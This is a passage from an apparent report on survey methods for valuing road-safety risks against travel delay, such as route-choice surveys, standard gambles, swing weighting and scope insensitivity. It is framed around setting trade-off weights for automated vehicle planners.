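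This could mean that respondents agreed with the values from earlier research that the designers used to space the levels. It could also mean that respondents reacted to each number's position on its scale, especially as the survey illustrated the levels with symbols to make the differences easier to see. The published results fit both explanations. A second version of the survey with different levels, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10 deaths, could distinguish them. People who respond to the numbers themselves would give the same exchange rate as before, while people who respond to position on the scale would give one more than twice as high. Schoeters and colleagues recommend research on how the levels and the gaps between them affect the results.

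An earlier Dutch study suggests that the concern is real. In *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (2017), Mouter and colleagues asked drivers to choose between routes on a road with 29 million trips a year. According to a summary in *Monetised benefits and costs manual (MBCM) parameter values* (Denne, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), drivers accepted 2.5 to 2.7 minutes of extra travel to avoid one death a year. That is 1.2 to 1.3 million hours per statistical life, about three times the Dutch figure from Schoeters and colleagues. The risks were much smaller, and one comparison involved a change from one death a year to five. The gap may have other causes, though. Drivers in the 2017 study saw no injury figures, so they may have assumed that a road with more deaths also had more injuries and counted both.

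### Deaths without traffic

Many route-choice surveys give the number of deaths or crashes on a road but not the amount of traffic. *Road Safety Valuation under a Stated Choice Framework* (Rizzi and Ortúzar, 2003) describes a survey of 342 drivers on Route 68, which runs about 120 km between Santiago and Valparaíso. Each driver made nine choices between routes with different tolls, travel times and numbers of fatal crashes a year. One choice was between a 90-minute trip for $7 on a road with 12 fatal crashes a year and a two-hour trip for $5 on a road with 20. Rizzi and Ortúzar, who did much to develop this approach, avoided probabilities because people handle them badly. In one earlier survey, many respondents could not tell that a 1 in 100 chance is greater than a 1 in 200 chance.

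The drivers accepted about 2.6 extra minutes of travel to avoid one fatal crash a year. The researchers converted this into a value per life using the road's actual traffic of 3.7 million vehicles a year and its average of 1.66 deaths per fatal crash. This gave $612,000 per statistical life and $6.24 per hour of travel time, which makes one statistical life equivalent to about 98,000 hours of travel. A nearly identical survey of 94 drivers on Route 5, a busier and more dangerous road, gave $1.49 million per life and $9.12 per hour, or about 164,000 hours per life.

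Rizzi and Ortúzar took the higher value of a life on the riskier road as evidence that people understood the risks, since economic theory predicts that safety is worth more where there is less of it. But drivers on the two roads would pay similar amounts per trip to avoid one fatal crash, 28 cents and 34 cents, and the difference could easily be chance. Most of the gap in the value of a life comes from multiplying these amounts by the number of trips per death, which is twice as high on Route 5. The cards did not show that number, so the gap may not be evidence that drivers understood the risks.

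Denne and colleagues, who reviewed these methods for New Zealand's transport agency, object that respondents can't judge a road's risk from its deaths without knowing its traffic. In their extreme example, a road with three deaths in a million trips is far safer than a road with one death in ten trips, but a respondent who sees only the deaths would choose the second. Rizzi and Ortúzar interviewed people who knew the road and compared routes with similar traffic, so the objection doesn't undermine the choice between two routes. But converting those choices into a value per life still requires drivers to have roughly the right traffic in mind. Schoeters and colleagues did state the traffic on their routes, although nobody knows how many respondents used that information.

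In New Zealand, Denne and colleagues tested route-choice questions in face-to-face interviews before their main survey, and the format failed. The questions used realistic numbers of deaths and injuries, but most people ignored these numbers. Some thought they were too low to matter, and many believed that they were good enough drivers, or had safe enough cars, to avoid the danger. The whole method has this problem, because realistic risks are too small to affect people's choices and larger ones don't describe any real road.

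The researchers solved this by asking about the whole country. In the final survey, 7,203 people chose between national road programmes with different costs to themselves and different numbers of deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries. They would pay NZ$4.30 a year to prevent one death, 22.5 cents to prevent a serious injury and 2.3 cents to prevent a minor one. Multiplying these amounts by the number of households or the number of adults, depending on whether people answered for their household or themselves, gives NZ$8.1 million to NZ$16.9 million per death and NZ$44,000 to NZ$92,000 per minor injury.

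Answers to a separate set of route questions, which didn't include crash risk, valued an hour of non-commuting car travel at about NZ$37. At that value, a minor injury is equivalent to 1,190 to 2,470 hours. The break-even point of 1,667 hours falls inside this range too, so the choice of route depends on whether respondents had their own budget or their household's in mind. Because time and safety were in different questions, no respondent traded one against the other.

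| Survey | What people chose between | Hours per statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| Rizzi and Ortúzar, Route 68 | Routes, no traffic figure | 98,000 |
| Rizzi and Ortúzar, Route 5 | Routes, no traffic figure | 164,000 |
| Denne and colleagues | National programmes, time valued separately | 218,000 to 455,000 |
| Schoeters and colleagues | Routes, traffic stated | 384,000 |
| Mouter and colleagues, drivers | Routes, narrower range of deaths | 1.2 to 1.3 million |

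Some of this thirteenfold spread must reflect real differences between countries and decades. But the two Dutch results differ by a factor of three, which suggests that survey design matters a great deal. Schoeters and colleagues' rate for deaths changes by only a few per cent when they drop different groups of respondents, but a planner faces much wider uncertainty than that.

### Newer ways of describing risk

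Recent surveys have tried to make safety easier to grasp. *Perceived traffic safety's impact on cycling route choice with street-level images* (Ito, Terra and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision model to score how safe streets look from a bicycle. Cyclists would accept 64 extra seconds of travel for a one-point improvement on a scale from very unsafe to very safe. This result is useful for judging comfort, but it does not give a weight for injuries, because a street can look safe and still have many crashes.

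Kavta, Azadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes*, surveyed 202 food delivery riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen. The riders chose between a short route they knew and a longer one with a 20% to 80% lower chance of "accident or close-calls". The researchers preferred percentages because a figure such as eight crashes a year can seem negligible, and they included near misses so that large percentages would be believable. On average, riders accepted 1.85 extra minutes for each 10% reduction in that chance (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 2.33).

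Converting a percentage reduction in risk into hours per event prevented requires knowing the starting risk. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 ends in a crash or near miss. A 10% reduction then prevents one such event per 100,000 deliveries, so 1.85 minutes per delivery comes to about 3,080 hours per event prevented. If the starting risk is one in 1,000, the total is only 308 hours. Riders could have assumed either starting risk, or had no figure in mind, and most of the events they pictured may have been near misses in which nobody was hurt.

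## Gambles and direct weighting for minor injuries

Most route-choice surveys leave out minor injuries, and the official US fraction for them comes from estimates of lost health, so neither shows what people would give up to avoid one. A standard gamble comes closer to measuring this. An interviewer asks people to imagine that an accident has left them with an injury and a known recovery period. They can accept the injury or choose a treatment that cures them at once if it works and kills them if it fails. The highest chance of failure they would accept is their indifference point, which measures how bad they consider the injury compared with death.

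If p is that chance, and a complete cure counts as no harm, then:

harm of the injury = p × harm of death + (1 − p) × 0

Someone who would accept at most a 2% chance of death to avoid an injury treats that injury as 0.02 of a death. At the official US rate of 628,000 hours per statistical life, the injury is equivalent to about 12,600 hours, so avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies a delay of about 45 seconds.

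The gamble involves no prices, and its probabilities are much larger than those in traffic. The method assumes that an outcome counts in proportion to its probability, as does planning that minimises expected harm. The treatment can risk a worse injury instead of death, in which case p is the harm of the milder injury as a fraction of the harm of the worse one.

### The British injury surveys

In 1991, Britain's transport department compared gambles with direct questions about willingness to pay. *The Value of Road Safety* (O'Reilly, Hopkin and colleagues, 1992) describes face-to-face interviews with a national sample of drivers and passengers, in which 409 people answered gambles and 414 answered willingness-to-pay questions. Everyone first ranked ten cards describing normal health, death and eight injuries that the department classed as serious. The willingness-to-pay group then said how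 much they would spend each year on a safety device that lowered their risk of a particular injury by a stated amount.

The table gives the average harm of four of these injuries as a fraction of a death.

| Injury | Gamble | Willingness to pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 days in hospital, full recovery in 3–4 months | 0.020 | 0.207 | 10 |
| 1–4 weeks in hospital, full recovery in 1–3 years | 0.055 | 0.229 | 4.2 |
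| 1–4 weeks in hospital, some permanent restrictions | 0.151 | 0.631 | 4.2 |
| Weeks or months in hospital, permanent pain | 0.233 | 0.872 | 3.7 |

Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips (1995), in *Valuing the Prevention of Non-fatal Road Injuries*, point out that the two methods gave "substantially and systematically different" values even though they rest on the same theory. The gap is widest for the mildest injury. To avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it, a car would accept a delay of 45 seconds using values from the gambles, or almost eight minutes using values from willingness to pay. Differences between the two groups of people don't explain this, because about a hundred respondents answered both sets of questions, and Hopkin and O'Reilly (1993), in *Revaluation of the Cost of Road Accident Casualties*, report that most of them also gave the injuries a lower value in the gambles.

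The willingness-to-pay answers seem less reliable. Figures in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) imply that people would pay an average of £170 a year to lower their risk of death by 4 in 100,000, and £91 to lower their risk of the mildest injury by 12 in 100,000. If that injury is 0.02 times as bad as death, they should have offered about £10 to avoid it. For the injury with some permanent restrictions, they offered £102 to lower the risk by 4 in 100,000 and only £124 to lower it by 12 in 100,000. Interviewers reported that some people seemed to have a fixed safety budget, which they offered for any improvement.

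The department therefore relied on the gambles alone. The average serious injury came out at 9.5% of a death, before medical costs and lost output.

### Refusals and tiny probabilities

Gambles work less well for the injuries that a slow-moving car is most likely to cause. Respondents in 1991 chose from a printed list of chances that ran from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100, plus a single option for "less than 1 in 100". The official US fraction for a minor injury, 0.003, is a chance of 3 in 1,000, so almost every sensible answer about a sprained wrist would fall under "less than 1 in 100". A longer list would not help much, because few people can tell whether their limit is 3 in 1,000 or 3 in 10,000, and the exchange rate differs tenfold between those answers.

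Many people also refuse to gamble at all. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that 75% would accept no risk of death to avoid the injury that heals in one to three years. The share was 41% for the injury with some permanent restrictions and 25% for the one with permanent pain. The median answer was zero for both injuries that heal completely, so an engineer who used the median would give no weight to an injury that can put someone in hospital for a month.

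Using the average has its own problem. If three-quarters of people answered zero and the average was 0.055, the remaining quarter must have accepted an average 22% chance of death to avoid an injury that heals. Some of them probably misunderstood the question or didn't take it seriously. The same calculation gives 26% for the injury with some permanent restrictions and 31% for the one with permanent pain. So among people willing to gamble, the acceptable risk rose only modestly with severity, and much of the difference between injuries came from how many people refused. This pattern makes the results less reassuring, although the researchers saw no obvious bias in the gambles.

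For cuts and bruises, interviewers asked the willingness-to-pay group directly, without a gamble, how much money would "just make up for" such an injury, followed by a quick and complete recovery. The average answer was £102, about one six-thousandth of the value of preventing a death.

Like the US grade for minor injuries, the department's "slight" category also includes neck injuries such as whiplash. Hopkin and O'Reilly assumed that whiplash made up a fifth of slight injuries and valued it using the two serious injuries that heal. This raised the average value of a slight injury to £4,405, 98% of which comes from whiplash. At the US rate of hours per statistical life, cuts and bruises are equivalent to about 104 hours and the average slight injury to about 4,480. The break-even point in the two-route example is 1,667 hours, so a car that predicts cuts and bruises should take the faster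 route, while one that uses the category average should take the slower one.

Asking about compensation suits minor injuries better than asking about a gamble that risks death, since most people know what a bruise feels like and can imagine being paid £100 for one. Researchers could also ask directly how many hours of delay would be as bad as a sprained wrist. They would need to interpret the answer carefully, because losing a hundred hours at once is probably worse than losing them a few minutes at a time.

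### Chaining answers together

Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, tried to make the trade-off between money and the risk of death easier by splitting it into steps. In interviews with 167 people in 1997, they first asked how much each person would pay to be certain of avoiding a non-fatal injury, and how much compensation they would need to suffer it. They then used a gamble to link the injury to death.

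The researchers changed the gamble because so many people had refused the earlier version. In the modified gamble, both treatments can kill, so nobody can choose complete safety. If ordinary treatment kills with probability q and otherwise leaves the injury, and the alternative kills with probability p and otherwise cures it, someone who finds them equally good has:

harm of the injury ÷ harm of death = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

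Suppose someone would pay £3,000 to avoid the injury and would need £6,000 to accept it. One of the standard formulas for combining the two amounts gives a value of £4,000 for the injury. If ordinary treatment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the patient, the value of preventing a death depends on the highest risk this person would accept from the alternative treatment.

| Highest acceptable risk | Injury as a fraction of a death | Value of preventing a death |
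|---|---|---|
| 11 in 1,000 | 0.010 | £400,000 |
| 6 in 1,000 | 0.005 | £800,000 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.001 | £4 million |

A difference of a few chances in a thousand in the acceptable risk changes the result tenfold, and people's actual answers varied widely. In the 1997 interviews, the mean acceptable risk was 4.1% and the median was 1.2%.

An engineer could use a similar chain to value a minor injury without using money. Suppose people would accept a 3% chance of the injury that heals in one to three years to avoid a sprained wrist, and a 5% chance of death to avoid that longer injury. The sprain then counts as 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 of a death, or about 940 hours. If each answer could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 240 to 3,800 hours, and the car could take either route depending on where in that range it falls. A third link would widen the possible error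 from a factor of four to a factor of eight.

The 1997 interviews allow a test of chaining because they covered two injuries. Analysts can value the worse injury directly, from what people said they would pay or accept, or indirectly, from the money value of the milder injury and a gamble between the two. Thomas and Vaughan (2015), in *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions*, argue that chaining fails this test because the two estimates are very different and "barely correlated". They quote several of the original researchers conceding a "seemingly systematic divergence". The sample was also small. The Health and Safety Executive's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* notes that the researchers trimmed it from 167 people to 135.

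This is a serious concern for anyone chaining from a sprain to death, because the indirect estimate relies on the same kind of link between a milder and a worse injury. The money answers may be partly responsible, though. In about 30% of cases, people would pay at least as much to avoid an injury as they would accept for suffering it, which conflicts with the method's assumptions about how people value money. A planner could leave the money answers out of the chain, but the gambles might still not agree.

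### Weighting outcomes directly

Designers can also set weights without asking the public about gambles. The usual framework is multiattribute utility, which scores each outcome from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best) and then adds up the weighted scores.

Asking people how bad or how important each outcome is may produce weights that don't match their choices, since people can rate outcomes without giving anything up. In a study that Hopkin and O'Reilly summarise, ten economists and research nurses placed the British injury cards on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings implied a value of £229,300 for the average serious injury, nearly four times the £58,494 from the gambles.

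Importance ratings are also ambiguous if nobody states the ranges. If a design team gives safety 80% of the weight and delay 20%, the exchange rate between them still depends on what counts as the worst level of each.

| Worst injury risk | Worst delay | Hours per minor injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 minutes | 13,333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 minutes | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 minutes | 133 |

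The team could end up with any of these cars and still believe it had settled the matter. In the two-route example, the car in the bottom row would take the faster route and the other two the slower one.

Swing weighting avoids this by having stakeholders value specific changes. Suppose a trip has a 20-minute delay and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury, and a stakeholder can remove only one of these. If they choose to remove the delay, that change gets 100 points. They then rate the value of removing the injury risk instead, and might give it 60 points.

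| Change | Points | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from 20 minutes to 0 | 100 | 5 per minute |
| Injury risk from 1 in 10,000 to 0 | 60 | 600,000 per injury |

Dividing 600,000 by 5 gives 120,000 minutes, or 2,000 hours, per minor injury. The faster route saves ten minutes, which are worth 50 points, but avoiding its injury risk is worth 60, so the car takes the slower route. This stakeholder has the more cautious car despite having given delay more points than injury.

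The team can check the answer by repeating the exercise with a worst delay of 60 minutes. Removing the delay is now worth three times as much, so the injury risk should get 20 points for every 100 given to delay. A stakeholder who gives it 60 points again has tripled the exchange rate to 6,000 hours, probably without meaning to.

Swing weighting still requires someone to judge a 1 in 10,000 chance. Whole numbers might make that easier. Over a million trips, for example, the faster route saves about 167,000 hours and injures 100 people. But Jones-Lee and Spackman describe pilot interviews in 1995–96 that replaced small personal risks with numbers of deaths and injuries prevented in the local area, and people's answers became slightly less sensitive to the size of the improvement. A safety team with time to do the arithmetic may do better than members of the public in an interview, but it should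 check its answers with more than one range.

Real driving involves more than two outcomes, and designers can easily forget one or count it twice. An objectives tree helps them avoid this by splitting a broad aim, such as driving well, into narrower aims until a computer can measure each one. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022) builds a generic tree for automated driving, proposes ways to measure its objectives, and supplies multiattribute utility functions, which it tests in simulation. Governments, manufacturers and passengers can adapt each part to their own ethical views. This approach makes the trade-offs easier to inspect but doesn't determine whose weights the car should use.

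### Asking experts to compare whole designs

Large aircraft carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. Engineers developing its successor faced a similar trade-off between preventing near-collisions and avoiding unnecessary alerts, because a system that only minimised near-collisions would alert pilots too often to be useful.

Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, asked experts to compare finished designs instead of stating weights. An expert sees the simulated performance of two designs and prefers one or calls them equal. The software starts with a guess about the weights, expressed as a probability distribution, and updates it after each answer. It assumes that:

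probability of preferring design A = Φ(weighted advantage of A ÷ uncertainty)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives 50% when neither design has an advantage and approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. The method can therefore tolerate occasional inconsistent answers. For the next comparison, the software can also choose the pair that should reduce its uncertainty the most. In tests on simulated experts with known weights, choosing pairs this way recovered the weights faster than choosing them at random, even when the experts made mistakes.

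Lepird first tried the method on two measures. The initial guess was a weight of 0.990 on near-collisions and 0.010 on alerts. After an expert compared designs, the weights were 0.508 and 0.492. The model scores each measure relative to a target rate, so the weights show how much it matters to meet each target, not how bad the expert considered an alert compared with a near-collision. Changing a target would change what the measure's weight means, just as changing a range does in swing weighting.

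The full application had twelve measures of safety and practicality. Aviation authorities, potential vendors and pilot associations compared five of the best designs so far. In their comments, they asked for improvements on three measures and were willing to accept losses on two others that were already better than expected. The weights inferred from their choices matched these comments, and the next round of designs improved on all three by 3% to 8%, with almost no loss on the other two.

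That result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Five designs make only ten pairs, too few to determine twelve weights without relying heavily on the initial guesses. One weight rose almost sevenfold even though that measure doesn't appear in the summary of the experts' comments. Lepird also cautions that the later designs started from the earlier ones and would probably have improved anyway. There were no resources for a comparison run with the old weights.

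The thesis gives the values of the twelve measures but not their names, to avoid putting "our sponsor's priorities on public trial", so outsiders can't work out how many unnecessary alerts the experts would accept to prevent one near-collision.

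## Why answers about small risks are unstable

Survey answers can supply a trade-off weight only if they change in proportion to the risk in the question. Answers about small risks often don't. For example, a driver might say they would pay $120 a year for a safety feature that lowers their annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and the same $120 for one that lowers it by 3 in 100,000.

| Risk reduction | Value of a statistical life | Hours per statistical life, at $20 an hour | Delay for a one-in-a-million chance of death |
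|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $120 × 100,000 = $12 million | 600,000 | 36 minutes |
| 3 in 100,000 | $120 × 100,000 ÷ 3 = $4 million | 200,000 | 12 minutes |

The driver gave the same answer to both questions, but a planner based on the first question puts three times as much weight on a death as a planner based on the second.

### Equal payments for unequal risks

Scope insensitivity of this kind is common in road-safety surveys. *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety* (Loomes and Sugden, 2022) describes a British national survey from 1982 that asked what people would pay for devices that lower a driver's annual risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to either 8 or 5. The larger reduction should be worth about two and a half times as much. But 34% of people offered the same positive amount for both, 13% offered nothing for either, and 11% offered more for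 the smaller reduction. The average offers work out at about £44 for the smaller reduction and £60 for the larger, which imply £2.21 million and £1.21 million per statistical life.

The 1991 injury survey had the same problem: tripling the risk reduction barely raised the average offer. Of the 395 people who valued both reductions, 178 offered the same amount for each and 37 offered more for the smaller one, even though the two questions were consecutive.

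Giving people more time and discussion did not make their answers stable. In 1995–96, Beattie and colleagues held focus groups of five or six people, interviewed the participants individually, and then brought the groups back together to comment on the answers. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that the interviews still showed marked scope insensitivity. People also tended to offer as much for part of a safety package as for the whole, and their offers depended on the order of the questions.

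This problem particularly affects planners because single manoeuvres carry far smaller risks than those in surveys. In the 1982 survey, offers were roughly proportional to the risk reduction raised to the power 0.34. If that pattern held for a reduction of one in a million, people would offer about £16, or £16 million per statistical life, which is 13 times the figure from the largest reduction. This is an extrapolation because respondents were not asked about so small a risk, but nothing in their answers suggests that the value per statistical life levels off as the reduction shrinks.

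Some people misread the numbers. The 1982 interviewers asked whether people would rather reduce one risk of death from 2 to 1 in 100,000 or another from 20 to 15 in 100,000. The second option removes five times as much risk, but 47% chose the first, perhaps because it halves the risk.

### Probability weighting

People may also understand a probability and still not give it proportional weight. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight w that people give to an outcome with probability p:

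w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, which gives a 50% chance a weight of 45%, a 1% chance a weight of 4%, and a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 72 in a million. With this weighting, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of a minor injury would justify a delay of about 8 minutes at official US values, instead of 7 seconds.

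The last figure is a long extrapolation of the formula, because the original gambles used chances of 1% or more. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events altogether, as many of the New Zealanders in the route-choice interviews seem to have done.

*The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment with 99 students on how people value small risks. In one question, the students stated what they would pay to remove a chance of losing £75 to theft. This is a useful test because £75, unlike an injury, has a known value. The table compares their average offers with the expected loss and with the loss implied by Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, assuming that people value money in proportion to its amount.

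| Risk removed | Expected loss | Loss with weighting | Average offer | Offer ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | £1.50 | £4.68 | £5.17 | £259 |
| 100 in 1,000 | £7.50 | £12.76 | £14.49 | £145 |
| 1 in 10 | £7.50 | £12.76 | £6.21 | £62 |
| 5 in 10 | £37.50 | £34.05 | £19.55 | £39 |

Applied to a £75 loss, the method used to estimate the value of a statistical life would give values from £39 to £259. The weighting formula predicts the offers fairly well for risks stated out of 1,000, but not for risks stated out of 10. No formula based on probability alone could predict both, because 100 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 are the same probability. The students probably reacted to the size of the number 100, even though the questions came with diagrams.

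Probability weighting doesn't explain the 1982 answers either. For reductions that leave some risk in place, the formula predicts that people would pay about 2.7 times as much to go from 10 to 5 in 100,000 as to go from 10 to 8, but they offered 1.4 times as much. So a designer can't correct survey answers by estimating γ and adjusting for it.

### Paying for safety and accepting danger

Under standard theory, willingness to pay and willingness to accept should be almost equal when the change in risk is small. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung and colleagues, 2005) puts the predicted difference at a few per cent at most, but reports a New Zealand survey that found a much larger gap.

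Respondents imagined that their household had to move. They could choose an area with the same road risk and living costs as their present one, or a cheaper area where the risk was 20% higher. A computer changed the difference in living costs until the choice became hard. Another set of choices offered a safer but more expensive area. For the 510 people whose two sets of choices both involved a 20% change in risk, the results were:

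| | To gain safety | To accept danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median per year | NZ$275 | NZ$2,250 | 8.2 |
| Mean per year, with answers capped at NZ$20,000 | NZ$1,672 | NZ$6,280 | 3.8 |

One explanation for the gap between buying and selling prices is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Another is bargaining. Someone who thinks a change in risk is worth somewhere between $200 and $500 might name the lower figure as a buyer and the higher one as a seller. The survey asked people to choose between areas partly to discourage bargaining, and Guria and colleagues conclude that the gap probably reflects real preferences.

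Evidence from auctions is mixed on whether experience narrows the gap. In one experiment, the gap for a foul-tasting but harmless substance shrank greatly over repeated rounds. In another, it disappeared for a chocolate bar but persisted for a sandwich with a small risk of food poisoning. Practice may therefore not help much with risks to health.

The gap matters most when a decision moves risk from one group to another. In an example from Guria and colleagues, a $50 million scheme diverts traffic from a busy area to a quiet one, preventing 50 deaths in the busy area and causing 25 in the quiet one. If every death is valued at $4 million, the net benefit is $100 million, twice the cost. If the added deaths are valued at $10 million each, because residents of the quiet area would have to accept more risk, they outweigh the 50 deaths prevented. The scheme then fails the cost-benefit test, and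 25 more people die than if it had gone ahead.

Routing software makes the same kind of decision when it sends cars down quiet streets to avoid a dangerous junction. Using a single exchange rate between risk and delay for everyone would minimise total harm for a given amount of delay, but it would expose some residents to extra risk that they wouldn't accept at that rate. The gap also makes the result depend on which route people regard as normal. If the slow route is normal, switching to the fast one means losing safety, whereas if the fast route is normal, switching to the slow one means giving up time to gain safety.

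### The measure that provides the safety

People's answers also depend on how a safety improvement is provided. In *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) asked 2,667 Swedes what they would pay for measures to protect pedestrians and cyclists. Some measures were private purchases, while others were public and paid for by everyone through a tax. The table gives average offers, in kronor per month, for halving the risk of an accident.

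| Type of measure | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing slips | 18.41 (studded tyres or shoes) | 11.81 (treating paths in winter) |
| Better lighting | 18.82 (on the bicycle or clothing) | 12.92 (along paths) |
| Phone app that signals to cars | 7.86 | 10.77 |

People offered more for the private versions of the familiar measures, as in most earlier research. The comparison is imperfect, since a cyclist may want a bicycle light for reasons that don't apply to a street lamp. The two versions of the app are a closer match, and people offered more for the public one. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suggest that people trusted an app from the authorities more than one from a company. The difference disappeared when they excluded people who offered nothing because, for instance, they thought taxes were too high or didn't believe the measure would work.

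Half the sample considered a 50% reduction in risk and the other half a 10% reduction, but their offers did not differ significantly. Equal offers imply that preventing an accident is worth five times as much when the reduction is 10%. People also offered about 10 kronor less for measures that came fourth than for measures that came first, which is as large as the difference between their offers for bicycle lights and for sensors that warn drivers at junctions.

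These people seem to have valued the lights and the apps more than the reduction in risk. A survey about automated cars could go wrong in the same way if it describes a safer car as one with a new sensor, because respondents may judge the sensor or its maker rather than the reduction in risk. To set a weight on delay, researchers would do better to describe what the planner will do, such as take a slower route or wait longer at a crossing.

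### Refusing to trade

Some people reject the question. Psychologists use the term protected value for something a person says they wouldn't give up for any amount of something else. A choice that sets such a value against money or convenience is a taboo trade-off, and people may find it offensive to consider one. In the New Zealand survey, more than 90 people said no saving in living costs would make up for a 20% higher road risk. The people who refused the 1991 gambles, and the drivers who say they would take the safest route no matter what, may have the same attitude.

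The usual reply is that the same people make these trades when nobody states them openly. Guria and colleagues observe that most people know cars are riskier than public transport, but drive anyway for comfort, convenience or speed. Answers also depend on how a question presents the trade. Loomes and Sugden report that far fewer people refused to take any extra risk in the modified gamble of 1997, which offered no completely safe option. People with a firm rule against risking death to avoid an injury should still have refused, because the question still asked them to accept more risk of death.

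The reply shows that few people place an infinite value on safety, but their refusals may still be meaningful. Someone can accept the risks of their own driving and still object to a government or a company putting a price on their safety. Guria and colleagues suggest that answering "no amount of money" may be a protest against agencies that ought to be protecting people. That objection is another reason to cap the risk that a car may impose on people who haven't agreed to it.

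An average depends on how refusals are counted, which the figure alone does not show. In the New Zealand survey, the researchers counted each refusal as NZ$20,000. More than 90 of the 510 people refused, and their refusals account for over half of the NZ$6,280 average. Counting each refusal as NZ$40,000 would have raised the average to at least NZ$9,800.

### Discovering preferences or constructing them

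This instability has two possible explanations. The first is that people have stable preferences and surveys measure them badly. Michael Jones-Lee, the economist behind much of the British research, defended this view. He defined true preferences as the ones people would reach with adequate information and careful reflection. In 1982, interviewers questioned some people again after a month. Many answers had changed considerably, but in no consistent direction, so errors of this kind could cancel out in a large sample.

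The other reading is that people construct their preferences while answering, using whatever cues the question provides. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic take this view and argue that ordinary willingness-to-pay surveys make unrealistic mental demands. The OECD cites the economist Jerry Hausman, who concludes more bluntly that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". Jones-Lee's colleagues Loomes and Sugden also came to doubt that consistent underlying preferences exist.

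Differences between question formats are the best evidence that people construct their valuations when asked, because averaging over a larger sample does not remove them. In the 1982 survey, a question about preventing 100 deaths a year implied a value of £7.35 million per statistical life for transport, while one about paying higher local taxes implied £280,000.

People seem to have stable views about which outcomes are worse, but they don't have a stable rate of exchange between them. Of the 342 people in the 1991 survey who had ranked death as worse than a permanently disabling injury, 38% offered the same amount to reduce the risk of either by 4 in 100,000, and another 13% offered more to reduce the risk of the injury.

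On the first reading, a designer who needs one number should find the most reliable survey, use its average and attach a margin of error. On the second, no survey can find the right number, because the procedure helps create it. The designer has to choose a procedure and defend the number by showing that the procedure was sound, much as a court defends a verdict by pointing to a fair trial. Gregory and colleagues propose building values step by step with multiattribute utility, the framework behind the swing weighting described earlier.

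The two sides recommend similar things in practice. Jones-Lee's ideal was a representative panel that would answer only after instruction and discussion. The two sides differ on what to do if two careful panels reach different exchange rates, such as 1,000 and 3,000 hours per minor injury. On Jones-Lee's view, the designer could average the rates or look for a flaw in one of the procedures. If people construct their preferences, both answers may be legitimate, and someone with the authority to choose between them has to do so.

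### Making small risks easier to grasp

Diagrams can help. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested three kinds in a telephone survey of Americans about side airbags. In the survey, the airbag lowered the annual risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000, from either 2.0 or 2.5. The reduction from 2.5 is twice as large as the reduction from 2.0, so people should have offered about twice as much for it. The Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999) includes an early account of the design, based on 1,104 interviews.

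| Aid posted to respondents | Did offers rise with the reduction? | Consistent with doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Risk ladder with a linear scale | Yes | No |
| Risk ladder with a logarithmic scale | Yes | Yes |
| Page of 25,000 dots | Yes | Yes |

This is the best evidence that better communication can fix scope insensitivity, although a test with only a twofold difference can't show how people would respond to a hundredfold one. An earlier attempt to explain risks as minutes in a year made no difference. Grids don't always work either. The interviewers in 1982 showed people graph paper with 100,000 squares and blacked out the number at risk, but more than half the sample still did not offer more for the larger reduction.

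The evidence for replacing percentages with counts of people is weaker. Respondents to the Swedish survey were told that halving the risk would prevent 10 of the 20 serious accidents a year in a town of 10,000, but their answers were still insensitive to the size of the reduction. The New Zealand survey, which used percentages of each household's own estimated risk, did better. People offered a median of NZ$600 for a 50% reduction and NZ$275 for a 20% reduction, a ratio of about 2.2, which is close to the 2.5 that theory predicts. This may be due more to the interviews, which were face to face and lasted about 45 minutes, than to the percentages. The theft experiment is a good reason to keep the same denominator throughout, whichever format researchers choose.

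Practice questions seem worthwhile. In the New Zealand study, the computer started from a random difference of $20, $100 or $400. This starting figure influenced people's first practice answers but had no detectable effect on their main answers. Practice therefore removed one distortion, but the wide gap between the amounts people would pay and the amounts they would accept remained, so the answers still did not fit standard theory.

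Pointing out inconsistencies has been less successful. Beattie and colleagues showed people the inconsistencies in their answers and let them make revisions, but according to Guria and colleagues, many still showed little or no sensitivity to the size of the risk. Feedback also has to be neutral. If an interviewer explains that a risk reduction three times as large ought to be worth three times as much, people may simply multiply their first answer by three. Their answers will then be consistent, but the exchange rate will depend entirely on which question came first.

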